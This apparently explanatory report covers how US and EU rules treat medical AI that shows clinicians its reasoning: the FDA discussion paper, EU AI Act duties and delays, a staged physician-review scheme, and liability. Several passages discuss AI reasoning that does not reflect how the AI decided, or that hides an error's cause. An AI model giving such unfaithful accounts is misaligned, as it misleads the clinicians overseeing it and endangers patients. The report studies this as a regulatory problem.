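The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and the agency received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). MedTech Dive wrote after the paper appeared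 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Most doctors who read an LLM's reasons are therefore probably using software that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency patient triage. Letting a clinician review its reasons does not take a system out of either group.

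In the Act, "providers" are the makers of a system and "deployers" are the organisations or professionals who use it. The table lists the provisions most relevant to displayed reasoning.

| Provision | Main duty or right |
|---|---|
| Article 13, information for users | Makers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and oversight. |
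| Article 14, human oversight | Makers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. |
| Article 26, duties of deployers | Deployers such as hospitals must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | People affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer about the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. |

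Article 14 addresses false reassurance more directly than Article 13 does. A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis might help a doctor interpret the output but also make that output harder to override. The Act requires makers to enable doctors to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated bad advice lower in quality, yet many still followed it.

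The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not cover a diagnostic system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where the right applies, the hospital must explain the decision to the patient, and handing over a chain of thought would not necessarily do that.

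Article 13 of the Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, but it does not require an explanation of every recommendation. It also requires makers to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna and colleagues cite Article 13 for the claim that the Act "mandates explanations for high-risk systems", although their own footnote quotes the requirement about interpreting output. The claim is too broad, but it is understandable because a maker could choose to comply partly by displaying reasoning, and Article 86 creates a right to an explanation in some cases. The policy they simulate, explaining every answer, goes further than the Act requires and so does not test it.

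Decision-support software can avoid regulation as a device only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA doesn't generally require this of software it regulates as a device, although Khanna and colleagues write that it requires interpretability for medical AI.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 86 was not postponed, and most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

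The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Makers therefore have little official detail on what counts as sufficient transparency.

Many older products may remain exempt from the new duties for longer. A system already on the market before its deadline comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules cover systems intended for public authorities. For a diagnostic LLM, the exemption could depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

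### Oversight that does not depend on reading the reasons

A regulator can also have professionals check an AI's decisions without relying on the AI's stated reasoning. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

Oversight could loosen in stages. A physician might approve every prescription before it takes effect for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The physician would judge each prescription against the patient's information, so the safeguard would still work if the AI gave no reasons or gave reasons that didn't reflect how it reached its decision.

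A physician who used the AI on 100 to 500 patients would probably see its common mistakes but could miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious error for 1% of patients, and the physician recognised every error, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 63% in the first 100 patients and more than 99% in the first 500. For an error affecting one patient in 1,000, those chances would be about 10% and 39%. Even if the physician found no errors among the first 500 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

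Reviewing prescriptions later would mainly protect future patients, because the current patient may already be using the treatment. A weekly sample of 5% of prescriptions would leave the other 95% unchecked. These limits are easier to accept for acne than for chest pain, and the restricted list of treatments may protect patients as much as the physician does.

A reviewer can still suffer from automation bias, since approving a finished prescription takes less effort than writing one. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

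Such a system would not fit the US exemption for decision support, which covers recommendations to a professional who makes the decision. After the first 100 patients, the system's prescriptions would take effect before a professional reviewed them.

### Who answers for an error

A clinician who relies on displayed reasoning usually remains responsible for the decision. In the United States, liability under state malpractice law generally depends on whether the clinician acted with the care expected of a reasonable professional. A persuasive explanation from the tool is unlikely to be a complete defence, especially if a quick look at the record would have exposed the error. A hospital may also be liable for its employees' mistakes or for failing to choose and supervise the tool properly.

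The maker's position is less certain. The maker could argue that the software qualified for the exemption because it was never meant to be the clinician's main basis for a decision. The clinician could reply that the maker presented the steps as the software's reasoning, and that no reasonable check would have revealed the old note behind the recommendation. FDA guidance creates no rights for either side, so it does not resolve the dispute. American courts have also disagreed about when software counts as a product under product liability law.

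Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that makers put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. National law still governs the clinician's negligence.

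The directive does not specifically address unfaithful explanations. If a maker discloses that its tool is wrong 8% of the time, a single wrong diagnosis may not prove that the tool is defective. A patient might have a stronger claim if they can show that the displayed steps hid the cause of the error and led the doctor not to investigate further. The patient would then need evidence of what the doctor would have done without those steps.
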